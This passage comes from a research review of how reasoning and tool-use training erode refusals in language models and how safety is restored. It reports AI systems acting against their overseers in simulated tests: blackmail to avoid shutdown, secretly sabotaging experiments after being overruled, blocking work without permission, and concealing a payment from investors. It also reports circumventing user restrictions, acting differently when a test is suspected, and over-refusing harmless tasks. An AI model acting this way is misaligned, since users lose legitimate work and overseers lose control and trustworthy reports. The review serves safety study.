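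Yin and colleagues studied the cliff most closely in two distilled R1 models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. DeepSeek made both from base models, so the cliff in them does not show that reasoning training suppressed earlier chat refusals. It fits missing coverage better, since the models had some tendency to refuse but no training to carry it from the reasoning trace into the answer.

Yin and colleagues also fine-tuned the two models on the 700 safety examples with the largest drops, which cut harmful-answer rates from about 32% to 5% and 3%. Training on the full set of about 40,000 examples cut them to 2.5% and 1%. This quick recovery suggests that the models already had much of what they needed to answer safely. The experiment doesn't show that choosing examples by the size of the drop mattered, because the other training sets were all much larger.

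### Reasoning and safety in the same neurons

In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in parts of the network that serve both reasoning and safety. They use the term reasoning-induced misalignment for harmful behaviour that appears when training or prompting strengthens certain patterns of reasoning. They compared neurons (the network's individual units) that were critical for safety with a control group. After fine-tuning on those patterns, reasoning and safety activity overlapped significantly more in the safety-critical neurons than in the control group, and greater overlap was associated with more forgetting.

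They also found that during inference, some attention heads attend less to the thinking trace, which helps the model refuse. This agrees with the head experiments on the refusal cliff, where information from the trace seems to reach the answer through particular heads.

The overlap correlates with forgetting, but changing the shared neurons would test the link more directly. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Yan and colleagues deactivated these neurons, misalignment increased and reasoning got worse. The neurons therefore seem to support both safety and reasoning, so a developer cannot protect either by removing them.

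### A penalty on movement along the safety direction

Zhu and colleagues tried to separate safety from reasoning using directions in the model's activations instead of individual neurons. For each of 520 harmful requests, they gave the model one conversation that ended in a fixed refusal and one that ended in compliance. They used the average difference in activations between the two as the safety direction at each layer. They found a reasoning direction in a similar way, by comparing correct solutions with the model's own wrong ones.

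In the middle and deep layers of two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, the reasoning and safety directions pointed slightly against each other. Their average cosine similarity was about −0.13 across the layers the researchers first chose to protect, so most movement along the reasoning direction was unrelated to safety. In the last layers of the larger model, the similarity reached about −0.75.

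They then trained both models on 10,000 reasoning examples with long traces and no harmful content. Probes could still separate harmful from harmless requests with an accuracy of 0.98, but a second probe, which predicted whether the model would refuse, did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. Zhu and colleagues conclude that training damaged the decision to refuse, not the recognition of harm. If the second probe read the activations at the end of the prompt, as their other comparisons between layers did, the models may instead have learned to think first and make the decision later, in the trace.

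To test whether movement along the safety direction causes the loss, they measured how far training had moved each activation along it,

$$d_\ell = (h_{\text{trained},\ell} - h_{\text{original},\ell}) \cdot \hat{S}_\ell,$$

and added a penalty for that movement to the usual training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \gamma \, \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{\ell \in M} d_\ell^{\,2}.$$

Here $\hat{S}_\ell$ is the safety direction at layer ℓ, and M is the set of protected layers. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary loss for imitating the reasoning examples, and γ is the strength of the penalty, set to 0.5. The table gives the results as percentages. The harmful-answer rates come from 300 requests. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and the AIME scores are averages over eight runs.

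| Model and test | Original | Reasoning training | Reasoning training with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, harmful answers | 10.0 | 20.3 | 10.0 |
| 3 billion, GPQA | 29.7 | 28.6 | 25.9 |
| 3 billion, AIME 2024 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| 7 billion, harmful answers | 13.3 | 25.3 | 11.3 |
| 7 billion, GPQA | 33.3 | 35.7 | 31.3 |
| 7 billion, AIME 2024 | 10.4 | 10.8 | 15.0 |

The penalty returned both models' harmful-answer rates to about their original level without any safety examples in the training data. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the two models recovered in different ways. In the larger one, harmful answers were concentrated in responses with long thinking, and the penalty made the model use long thinking less. Its safety may have recovered for the same reason that distilled R1 models became safer without a reasoning trace.

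The smaller model gives a better test, because its long-thinking responses themselves became less harmful. When Zhu and colleagues protected seven layers, movement in those layers fell almost to zero, but it continued in later layers and the harmful answers remained. Safety recovered only when they protected 14 layers, so the relevant change was evidently not confined to a few layers.

The link between movement and harm is also less clear than the penalty results suggest. In the 7-billion model, activations moved away from the safety direction in every layer the team first chose, but in the 3-billion model the movements went both ways and nearly cancelled out. The team reports positive correlations between movement and harm across requests, of 0.475 for the smaller model and 0.277 for the larger. They define a positive $d_\ell$ as movement towards safety, so a positive correlation would mean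 that harm rose with movement towards safety, the opposite of what they conclude, unless they reversed the sign or used the size of the movement.

The results also do not establish that better reasoning makes models less safe. The gains in reasoning were small and uneven. The smaller model's score on AIME 2025 rose from 0.4% to 4.2%, or about one more problem out of 30, but the other AIME differences were within the variation between runs, and GPQA changed by less than three points. In the same study, the rate of harmful answers fell after reasoning training from 12.7% to 5.0% in Google's Gemma 3 4B, and it also fell in both training runs of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Zhu and colleagues therefore describe reasoning-induced misalignment as conditional, meaning it appears only with some models and data.

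### Why fixed refusals are easy to forget

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) suggest in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that refusals are more fragile than other learned behaviour partly because of their wording. When they gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 1,000 harmful requests, half of its responses began "I cannot provide information". With 1,000 ordinary requests, the most common opening appeared only about 1% of the time.

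They call such a narrow response pattern an outlier, because it hardly depends on the request and is unlike the model's usual language. To measure the second property, they use perplexity, which for a response r to a prompt x is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(r \mid x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{|r|} \log p(r \mid x)\right),$$

where |r| is the number of tokens and p is the original model's probability for the response. A perplexity of 4 means that the original model found the text about as hard to predict as a repeated choice among four equally likely tokens.

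If a fixed refusal is an outlier, a model should learn it in much the same way as any other fixed sentence. Zhang and colleagues trained models to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal, an unrelated fixed sentence or a natural response that explained the danger of that particular request. The models learned to reproduce both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 training steps, even for new requests. The two also required similarly large changes, with gradient sizes of 59 and 54, compared with 7 for the natural responses. (The gradient measures how strongly an example pushes on the weights.)

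Safety training on natural responses also weakened less during later training. In one experiment, a Llama model was trained on either fixed refusals or natural responses, then on 10,000 harmless instructions. Its harmful-answer rate rose from 41.9% to 79.8% with fixed refusals and from 35.1% to 60.6% with natural responses. The average perplexity of the model's safety responses was 38.4 with fixed refusals and 3.6 with natural ones.

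The same pattern appeared with mathematics. After training on about 7,500 school-level problems with worked solutions, the model with fixed refusals refused 16.2% of harmful requests, down from 60.6%. The model with natural responses did better, but its refusal rate still fell by about half, from 67.7% to 34.2%.

Perplexity alone explains little of this. Its correlation with the later increase in harm was between 0.49 and 0.67 within each model and dataset, but only 0.28 when Zhang and colleagues combined all the models and datasets. The natural responses were also much longer than ordinary refusals and more specific to each request, and the gradient measurements cannot separate the effects of perplexity, length and specificity. None of the models wrote long thinking traces, so the account applies to forgetting in general, not to failures that begin in the trace.

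### Forgetting, suppression and rationalization compared

The three explanations make different predictions.

| Observation | Forgetting | Suppression | Rationalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers without a trace | Refusals still fail | Refusals return if the trace triggers the block | Refusals return |
| Refusal signal during the trace | Weak from the start | Strong until the end | Falls as excuses appear |
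| Harmful answers with no excuse in the trace | Expected | Expected | Not expected |
| Researchers remove a few attention heads | Little effect | Refusals return | Refusals return only if those heads carry the excuse |

All three explanations allow a model to recognize a dangerous request and answer it anyway, so finding that models still recognize harm does not show which explanation is right. Even forgetting can remove the habit of refusing without removing the knowledge of what is harmful. The finding rules out only the idea that reasoning training makes models unable to tell which requests are harmful.

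The distilled R1 models refuse again when they answer without a reasoning trace, which is strong evidence against simple forgetting. Forgetting is a better explanation for Zhang and colleagues' models, which lost their refusals without learning to write long traces. It probably also contributes in s1.1-7B, where the compliance score had already changed by the end of the prompt. In that model, rationalization seems to add to a change that training had made.

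Changing one sentence changed the model's internal state, and reversing that change brought back refusals, so rationalization causes some failures. It can't be the only cause, since at least 40% of each model's harmful answers had no self-jailbreaking sentence before them.

Suppression and rationalization are harder to separate, and they may be parts of the same process. A model might write an excuse in its trace, and the heads that Yin and colleagues identified might then carry it to the point where the answer begins. The two teams did their main experiments on different models, so their results don't show whether this happens. Researchers could test this by removing those heads from one model and comparing harmful answers that follow an excuse with those that don't. If refusals returned only where there had been an excuse, the heads would be carrying the rationalization. If refusals returned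 in both cases, the heads would be suppressing them for some other reason.

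## Tool use and long tasks that safety training did not cover

In most of the tests described so far, the worst a model could do was write a harmful answer. An agent is a model that works through a task by calling tools, such as email or a web browser, and reading the results, so it can also do harm by acting. Refusal training that uses only chat may have little effect on what an agent does. Anthropic now blames such a gap for misconduct by its Claude 4 models in simulated tasks. Controlled studies of smaller models found similar gaps, but some also found that training on harmless tool use made models behave less safely.

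### The gap in Claude 4's safety training

In 2025 Anthropic published simulated tests for what it calls agentic misalignment, in which an agent takes a harmful action to protect itself or its goals. In the best-known test, the model handles a company's email, learns that an engineer is about to shut it down, and finds evidence that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's summary of its later research on the problem. No user asks for blackmail, so the model has no harmful request to refuse and must instead reject a harmful option it found itself.

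*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the misconduct largely to gaps in what safety training covered. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, the vast majority of its data on helpful and harmless behaviour was chat without tool use. The team says this had been enough for models that people mostly used for chat. This is Anthropic's explanation of its own models' behaviour, and outsiders cannot check it without the training data.

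In the Claude 4 system card (2025), Anthropic reported that early versions of Opus 4 often followed harmful instructions in a system prompt, even though the model normally resisted such uses strongly. For example, when the system prompt described it as a shopping assistant for illegal markets, an early version used its tools to search for illegal goods. Early versions also agreed in almost every case to help an app deceive its users, for instance by selling them sham medical products. While investigating this behavior before release, Anthropic discovered that it had mistakenly left out the only fine-tuning dataset with harmful system prompts.

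The finished model's compliance in the deception test fell back to the low level of earlier Claude models. This looks like direct evidence of missing coverage, although Anthropic does not think the omission was the only cause and made several changes to its safety training to fix the problem. The same weakness affected outside testing by Apollo Research, which found more strategic deception in an early version than in any other model it had studied. Anthropic attributed this largely, but not entirely, to the model's deference to harmful system prompts.

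### How Anthropic tested the rival explanations

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the misconduct. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded bad behaviour. Training for other abilities might have taught habits that spread to these situations. Or safety training might have given the model too little guidance, so that it fell back on patterns from its pretraining data, which included science fiction in which AI systems misbehave.

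They favour the last explanation, partly because of an experiment in which Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its safety training on a smaller model. Anthropic reports that the rate of misconduct fell slightly and soon levelled off. If this training had been rewarding misconduct, the rate should have risen.

The team also changed the AI's name in a test where the model could sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude, though the rate was still high under its own name. Safety training had apparently shaped the character called Claude more than the model's general idea of how an AI behaves. To change that idea, the team trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI systems, none specifically about blackmail, before giving it ordinary chat training. The resulting model misbehaved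 significantly less in the agent tests than one trained without the stories.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues gave four versions of a small model different amounts of training on Anthropic's principles, then gave all four the same reinforcement learning for harmlessness. Behaviour improved even in the baseline version, and the versions that started out better stayed ahead. The researchers take this as evidence against both of the other explanations.

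The experiment is good evidence against accidental rewards in the harmlessness training, but it hardly tests whether capability training caused the misconduct, because it used only environments that target harmlessness. A proper test would add reinforcement learning on coding or tool use and check whether misconduct increased. The experiment also does not show that the improvements would survive later capability training, the stage at which open models lost refusals. Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the agentic misalignment tests. This evidence is more relevant, but those models also received other improvements, and Anthropic does not say how it ordered the stages.

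Success with new safety data doesn't prove that its absence caused the problem either. Suitable examples might correct misconduct whatever had produced it.

### Tool descriptions and system prompts in chat data

Kutasov and colleagues tested the coverage explanation more directly by changing the setting of their safety examples but not the requests. They gave the base model under Claude Sonnet 4 some initial training, then applied reinforcement learning with several mixtures of safety environments. In the simple environments, the user made a harmful request or tried a jailbreak, with a brief system prompt or none.

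For the augmented environments, the team added tool definitions, which tell a model what tools it has and how to call them. The team also wrote longer and more varied system prompts, some describing circumstances that might make the harmful request seem acceptable. The model never needed the tools and always talked to a human user, so these environments were still chats rather than agent tasks.

Adding these environments to the mixture made the model improve faster on "honeypot" tests, which give an agent a chance to misbehave. The team calls this effect small but significant in the results, but writes in the introduction that the training "substantially reduced agentic misalignment". The more modest description is safer to rely on because it accompanies the experiment itself. The team also presents the tools and system prompts as one change, so the effect of the tool definitions alone is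 unclear.

Even a small effect is informative because the tools had no function. It suggests that the model's safe behavior depended partly on the conversation looking like plain chat, and that safety examples with a different appearance helped it behave safely in more kinds of conversation.

### Why similar examples were not enough

Missing coverage seems to involve more than unfamiliar situations, since training on similar situations only partly reduced misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write scenarios much like the honeypot tests, then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the model did not take the harmful option. The average rate of misconduct across blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell from 22% to 15%.

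They then generated new responses under a temporary system prompt that encouraged the model to think about ethics, and removed the prompt before training. In these responses the model behaved the same way but also explained why it rejected the harmful option. Misconduct fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger dataset.

| Data used to fine-tune Sonnet 4 | Amount (tokens) | Misconduct (%) |
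|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Honeypot scenarios, harmful option not taken | about 30 million | 15 |
| Honeypot scenarios, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3 |
| Honeypot scenarios, with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | 1 |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1 |

The advice data is the most surprising because it contains no agent tasks. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much automated defences should be able to do without human approval. The assistant declines to pick a threshold, explains what the decision involves, and suggests ways to respond faster while keeping people in charge. Claude revised each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. When the team skipped that revision, the misconduct rate was 19%.

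So chat data can improve an agent's behaviour if the responses teach something that applies to acting as well as talking. Claude 4's problem seems to have been that its particular chat data carried over poorly to tool use. The lack of tools in that data was only part of the reason.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found the same thing in open models, though Anthropic staff also took part. They first trained the models on documents discussing a written specification of good behaviour, then on single-turn chats that followed the specification. In agent tests, misconduct fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training on chats with written reasoning, but without the documents, gave misconduct rates of 48% and 14%, respectively.

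A simpler experiment in the same study suggests why the documents helped. Two Llama models learned the same cheese preferences from the same chats. One had previously been trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that linked them to American values. The first model then preferred cheaper options in fashion and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions, so the chats alone had not determined how the models generalized.

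With enough examples, though, the documents may be unnecessary. When Li and colleagues increased the number of chats with written reasoning to as many as 80,000, misconduct in Qwen3-32B fell close to zero without the documents. At that point the test could no longer distinguish the two methods, so a harder test might still show a difference.

### How far the improvement in Claude extends

Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the agentic misalignment test. Kutasov and colleagues disclose that Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are the only production models trained on scenarios resembling the test, so Haiku 4.5's score is weaker evidence that it behaves well in other situations. Sonnet 4.5 also almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those training scenarios.

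Later models still misbehave in other simulated tasks. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested models from six developers. In one scenario, an agent runs experiments for an AI company, and its managers have overruled its objection to one of them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. No Claude model interfered secretly, but Opus 4.5 blocked or altered the work without permission in 8 of 20 runs, and Opus 4.6 in 13.

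These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers were searching for failures and refined this scenario mainly against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini also remarked in 12 runs that it might be in a test, so it might act differently in real use. Still, the results show that a perfect score on one set of agent tests guarantees little about performance on another.

### Refusing to give information and refusing to act

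Chat and tool use are easier to compare on refusal of harmful requests than on blackmail. In late 2024, GPT-4o mini and an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash refused roughly 90% or more of the requests in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests for text. In *AgentAlign*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that the same models refused only 18.2% and 9.1%, respectively, of the harmful tasks in AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives models simulated tools and has 176 harmful tasks and 176 harmless counterparts.

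Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to a lack of safety training for agents. This is the most likely explanation, because the same version of each model refused in one setting and complied in another. But the two benchmarks contain different requests, and AdvBench had been public since 2023, so developers may have trained their models on similar requests. The difference may therefore partly reflect less familiar requests as well as the move from text to action, and only a test with matched requests could separate the two effects.

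A model with tools can still refuse most harmful tasks. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 86.4% of them, though it also refused 15.9% of the harmless ones. Three smaller open models refused between zero (Ministral 8B) and 52.8% (Functionary, a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with extra tool training) of the harmful tasks. The main comparison doesn't include Functionary's Llama parent, so it cannot show whether the extra training reduced refusals.

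To fill the gap, the team built a dataset of about 18,700 examples. It listed sequences of tool actions that could serve a harmful purpose, then wrote both harmful and harmless tasks based on the same sequences. Claude 3.5 Haiku generated the refusals, and another model carried out the harmless tasks in a simulated environment.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused, before (%) | Harmful tasks refused, after (%) | Harmless tasks refused, before (%) | Harmless tasks refused, after (%) |
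|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.0 | 79.5 | 0.0 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.6 | 85.8 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Functionary | 52.8 | 88.6 | 0.6 | 12.5 |

A system prompt telling the models to refuse harmful tasks did much less. It doubled Qwen's refusal rate to 44.3%, but raised Ministral's only to 0.6%. Qwen apparently already had some tendency to refuse that an instruction could bring out, while Ministral had to learn nearly all of it from the new data. Over-refusal increased most for Functionary, which ended up refusing one in eight harmless tasks.

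### Erosion from harmless agent training

*Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) compared five instruction-tuned models before and after tool training. The researchers fine-tuned three open models on harmless web tasks and, separately, all five on harmless coding tasks. They then gave the models harmful tasks of the same kind. Each cell in the table gives the percentage before and after training.

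| Model and domain | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 2.4 → 22.4 | 23.8 → 61.9 | 31.7 → 7.9 |
| GLM-4 9B, web | 5.5 → 17.0 | 27.0 → 54.0 | 3.2 → 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, web | 3.0 → 7.3 | 14.3 → 57.1 | 3.2 → 12.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 71.8 → 71.8 | 43.4 → 66.1 | 15.2 → 2.6 |
| GLM-4 9B, code | 22.6 → 72.6 | 63.3 → 72.4 | 13.7 → 1.5 |
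| Qwen2.5 7B, code | 70.2 → 85.5 | 58.3 → 86.0 | 6.0 → 3.1 |
| GPT-4o mini, code | 41.1 → 70.2 | 30.1 → 42.0 | 40.1 → 37.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.8 → 83.9 | 50.2 → 77.8 | 19.9 → 3.2 |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after training. Hahm and colleagues conclude that training also consistently reduced refusals, but refusals of web tasks rose slightly in GLM and more clearly in Qwen. These two models completed more harmful tasks mainly because they had become better at using a browser.

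The web percentages are consistent with a set of 63 harmful tasks. Before training, Qwen completed 9, refused 2, and failed at the other 52 without refusing. After training, it completed 36 and refused 8. Since Qwen had rarely refused to begin with, the problem was that safety training had not covered these tasks, not that later training eroded its refusals. The gap became visible only when the model became able to complete them.

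Llama shows both failures. It completed 15 of the 63 harmful tasks before training and 39 afterwards, while its refusals fell from 20 to 5. Its success rate on the tasks it did not refuse rose from 35% to 67%. If it had kept all 20 refusals and gained the same skill, it would have completed about 29 tasks. Greater skill therefore accounts for roughly 14 of the 24 additional tasks it completed, and lost refusals for roughly 10.

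The coding results show clearer erosion of refusals, though the amount varies by model. Gemini's refusal rate fell from 19.9% to 3.2%, and GLM's fell from 13.7% to 1.5%. Llama's refusals also fell sharply, apparently without any gain on harmless coding tasks, although the trained model had a success rate of 84.3% in a later test in the same paper. GPT-4o mini kept most of its refusals.

Even where refusals had nearly vanished, the models could still refuse. Every refusal by the original Llama model on the web tasks began with "I cannot". When the researchers made the trained version begin each response with "I can't", it refused all the harmful tasks, but its success on harmless ones fell by half. Better opening phrases, found by an automatic search, restored many refusals and lowered performance on harmless tasks by only 1.8%.

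### Reinforcement learning for search

Hahm and colleagues trained models by imitation, but developers often teach tool use by rewarding success. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen and Llama models to answer factual questions with a search tool. On 871 harmful requests, the trained models initially seemed as safe as the instruction-tuned models they started from, with refusal scores within one point. They often turned a harmful request into a harmless search, for example about the legal consequences of a crime.

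The searches themselves were less reliably safe. When a diagnostic condition led the models to search before they could decline, the trained models' search-safety scores fell by up to 69.6%. The instruction-tuned models' searches also became less safe, but less so. Even under ordinary conditions, the trained Llama model issued harmful queries in a substantial share of cases.

This study therefore found both failures in the same models. Coverage was already incomplete in the instruction-tuned versions, whose refusals did not fully extend to search queries, and reinforcement learning then eroded the partial safety they had. Yang and colleagues attribute this erosion to the reward, which favours queries that closely match the question. That fits the covariance argument of Cho and colleagues, in which safety falls when less safe behaviour receives more reward. Here, however, the models learned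 to write closely matching queries on harmless questions and then did the same on harmful ones.

A test that measured only refusals would have missed this erosion, because it affected a behaviour that chat models rarely show. Yang and colleagues restored search safety without any harmful training data by penalizing shifts in the model's activations towards harmful searches during training. Zhu and colleagues used a similar method for reasoning.

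### Leaking after harmless tool training

The model used to write the tool-use examples may also matter. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 1,000 synthetic examples of tool use, then put it in a scenario from Anthropic's agentic misalignment tests where it could leak confidential information. The original model leaked information in 4.6% of runs, and the model trained on harmless examples written by Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 15.5%.

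The rate varied with the source of the examples. It was 11.0% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote examples from the same tasks and instructions, and 7.3% with ToolACE, a public collection of tool-use data. When Dixit had Gemini include harmful actions, such as interfering with another agent's programs, the rate rose to 24.9%. Removing those actions from the examples only lowered it to 24.6%. Dixit suggests that the instruction to write harmful examples also affected other parts of the examples, perhaps the order of the steps or the choice of tools.

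The rise to 15.5% is a form of erosion, because the same model behaved better in the same scenario before the further training. It differs from the loss of a chat refusal, since Meta may never have trained Llama for such situations. The parent model's low rate could have come from general safety training that happened to carry over, or from a limited ability to recognize an opportunity to leak.

The fine-tuned models' leaking rates ranged from 7.3% to 24.9%, but all the models got worse by similar amounts on general safety tests covering hazardous knowledge, bias, toxicity and truthfulness. A developer using only those tests would have had no reason to prefer one dataset to another.

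All 1,000 runs per model used the same prompt, so the evidence is narrower than it may appear from the number of runs. Dixit tested one model family, left thinking out of the training examples, and used imitation as a stand-in for reinforcement learning. Blackmail rates stayed below 3%, and none of the models schemed in a separate set of tests. The safest conclusion is that training on harmless tool-use data can make one kind of misconduct more common, by an amount that depends on the data.

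### Harmful aims the model has to infer

Agents often work from long documents, code or search results, so they may have to infer what a task is for. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested whether models refuse a harmful request when they can only infer its aim from information scattered through a text. They compared this with stating the same aim outright, using 100 AdvBench requests and 15 models, some with reasoning training and some without.

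On average, the models responded safely 95% to 100% of the time when the text stated the aim explicitly, and 40% to 60% of the time when they had to infer it. The lower figures came from longer texts, but length alone cannot explain the gap, because most models still refused explicit requests in a text of 64,000 tokens.

Newer models varied widely. At that length, GPT-5.2 handled 75% to 82% of the inferred aims safely, while Gemini 3 Flash handled 2% to 14% safely. Fu and colleagues counted an answer as unsafe only if it fully served the harmful aim, so the safe share includes incomplete answers and cases where the model may have misunderstood the text. The rates of deliberate refusal were probably lower than these figures.

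This is the clearest evidence of missing coverage among the studies of refusals, because it compares the same models on the same aims in two forms. It doesn't identify a training stage as the cause, since developers of the closed models have not said whether their safety data includes aims the model has to infer.

The models reconstructed similar harmless aims with high accuracy, so difficulty in finding and combining the relevant passages does not explain the result. But a model can reconstruct an aim without noticing that it is harmful. More reasoning effort made the models refuse more often, apparently in part because they recognized the harm more often. In the self-jailbreaking cases that Yong and Bach studied, by contrast, the models had usually recognized the harm and complied anyway.

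Lynch and colleagues describe a similar failure in a longer task. An agent built on GPT-5.5 helps the fictional founder of a company that is closing down. The files show an unexplained payment to the founder and an instruction from a lawyer not to send investors a final figure without her approval. The agent sent the figure, left the payment out of a reply to an investor's question, and removed it from a financial record when the founder asked. It refused only when he told it to rewrite board minutes to make the payment seem approved.

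None of the earlier requests was openly criminal, and the agent never wrote that it was helping to hide fraud. But in another run of the same scenario, GPT-5.5 identified the problem and refused to send the figure. The model could therefore detect the harm from the files, but did not do so reliably during a series of ordinary-looking tasks.

### Tasks that run for hours or days

Long tasks add another problem, because an agent may lose track of what its user allowed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model built to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's existing tests had not covered, and the company paused access to it.

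Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a technical restriction. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes found a way around the restriction. In one case it published a result that its user had told it to share only inside the company. The users had asked for legitimate work and the model pursued it by means they had not allowed, so these were not refusal failures.

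OpenAI describes gaps in testing and monitoring, and does not attribute the failures to missing safety data. Many of its safeguards checked one action at a time, so a series of acceptable-looking steps could lead to an outcome that no one would have approved. The company added tests based on the failures it had seen and a monitor that follows a whole task and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them than the old ones had, and the company judged those they missed to be of low severity.

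OpenAI's models became worse at remembering instructions as a task went on, and training them to remember made them keep to the user's limits for longer. This is consistent with a gap in safety training, because a model that learned to follow instructions in short exchanges would have had little practice at obeying a limit set hours earlier. OpenAI published no rates from before and after this training, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

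## Restoring safety after reasoning training, and what it costs

After a model has learned to reason, developers can give it another round of safety training, called realignment. This usually makes the model refuse harmful requests again, even if it refused few to begin with. In an early test in March 2025, realignment also reduced one model's reasoning accuracy by nearly half. Later teams cut that loss to a few points, and sometimes to nothing, by changing the training examples, limiting changes to the weights or using reinforcement learning. Many realigned models also refuse harmless requests, which has been harder to fix.

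### The Safety Tax experiment

Huang and colleagues realigned three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models: s1.1, LIMO and the distilled R1 model. They trained each model to imitate safe responses to 1,000 harmful requests, updating all the weights over five passes through the data. They compared two datasets. In DirectRefusal, every response had the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a short refusal. The other dataset was a sample from Jiang and colleagues' SafeChain, in which responses contain long reasoning about the particular request before the refusal.

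A classifier then judged each model's answers to 1,000 new harmful requests from BeaverTails. The table gives the results for s1.1 as percentages.

| Model | Harmful answers | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (parent) | 16.7 | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 |
| s1.1 | 60.4 | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 |
| s1.1 with DirectRefusal | 0.8 | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 |
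| s1.1 with SafeChain | 30.8 | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 |

The short refusals made s1.1 much safer than its parent but also worse at reasoning than it, cancelling everything that reasoning training had added. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but it removed only about half of the harmful answers. Huang and colleagues called the lost accuracy the "safety tax". The drop on AIME after SafeChain was three problems out of 30, which could be chance, but accuracy also fell on the two larger tests.

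For the other two models, they measured reasoning only on GPQA. Each cell gives the percentage before realignment, after DirectRefusal and after SafeChain.

| Model | Harmful answers | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1 | 50.7 / 6.3 / 42.1 | 55.6 / 40.4 / 54.5 |
| LIMO | 29.5 / 1.2 / 30.5 | 49.5 / 34.8 / 41.4 |

Training LIMO on SafeChain lowered its accuracy by eight points without making it any safer, which contradicts Huang and colleagues' claim that either dataset significantly improves safety. The same training lowered the distilled R1 model's accuracy by only one point. Huang and colleagues suggested that the drop was smaller because an R1 model had generated the SafeChain responses, so they resembled the distilled model's own output.

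Some of the remaining answers that the classifier flagged as harmful were not dangerous. In one case, a realigned model had listed several when asked for a swear word in Spanish.

### What a single recipe can show

Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between safety and reasoning ability seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. But they tried only one training recipe and two datasets, neither of which included harmless requests. They acknowledged that the result might not hold for reinforcement learning.

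Their learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, may have made the loss worse. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the same rate to train s1.1-7B on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples with long safety reasoning, and mean accuracy fell from 57.8% to 40.7%. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 model on STAR-1 at a tenth of that rate, and its score on each of four reasoning tests changed by less than two points. The two models differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rate, but it shows that a large loss isn't inevitable.

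Some of the lost accuracy may also come from refusals rather than from worse reasoning. A model trained to give one response to a thousand different requests may also give it to a mathematics problem. In *LoRA Is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) found that a model they had fully fine-tuned on DirectRefusal often declined programming tasks unless the test software started the answer for it. Xie and colleagues found that their models kept repeating phrases from the safety data, which they said explained why responses to mathematics problems had changed so much. Huang and colleagues did not measure refusals of harmless requests, so it is unknown how much of the safety tax they measured came from refusals.

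### Longer safety reasoning

SafeChain was meant to avoid this problem by keeping the long reasoning that reasoning models normally produce. The full dataset has about 40,000 examples. Jiang and colleagues reported that training on it made models safer and improved some reasoning scores. Later tests by other teams were less favourable.

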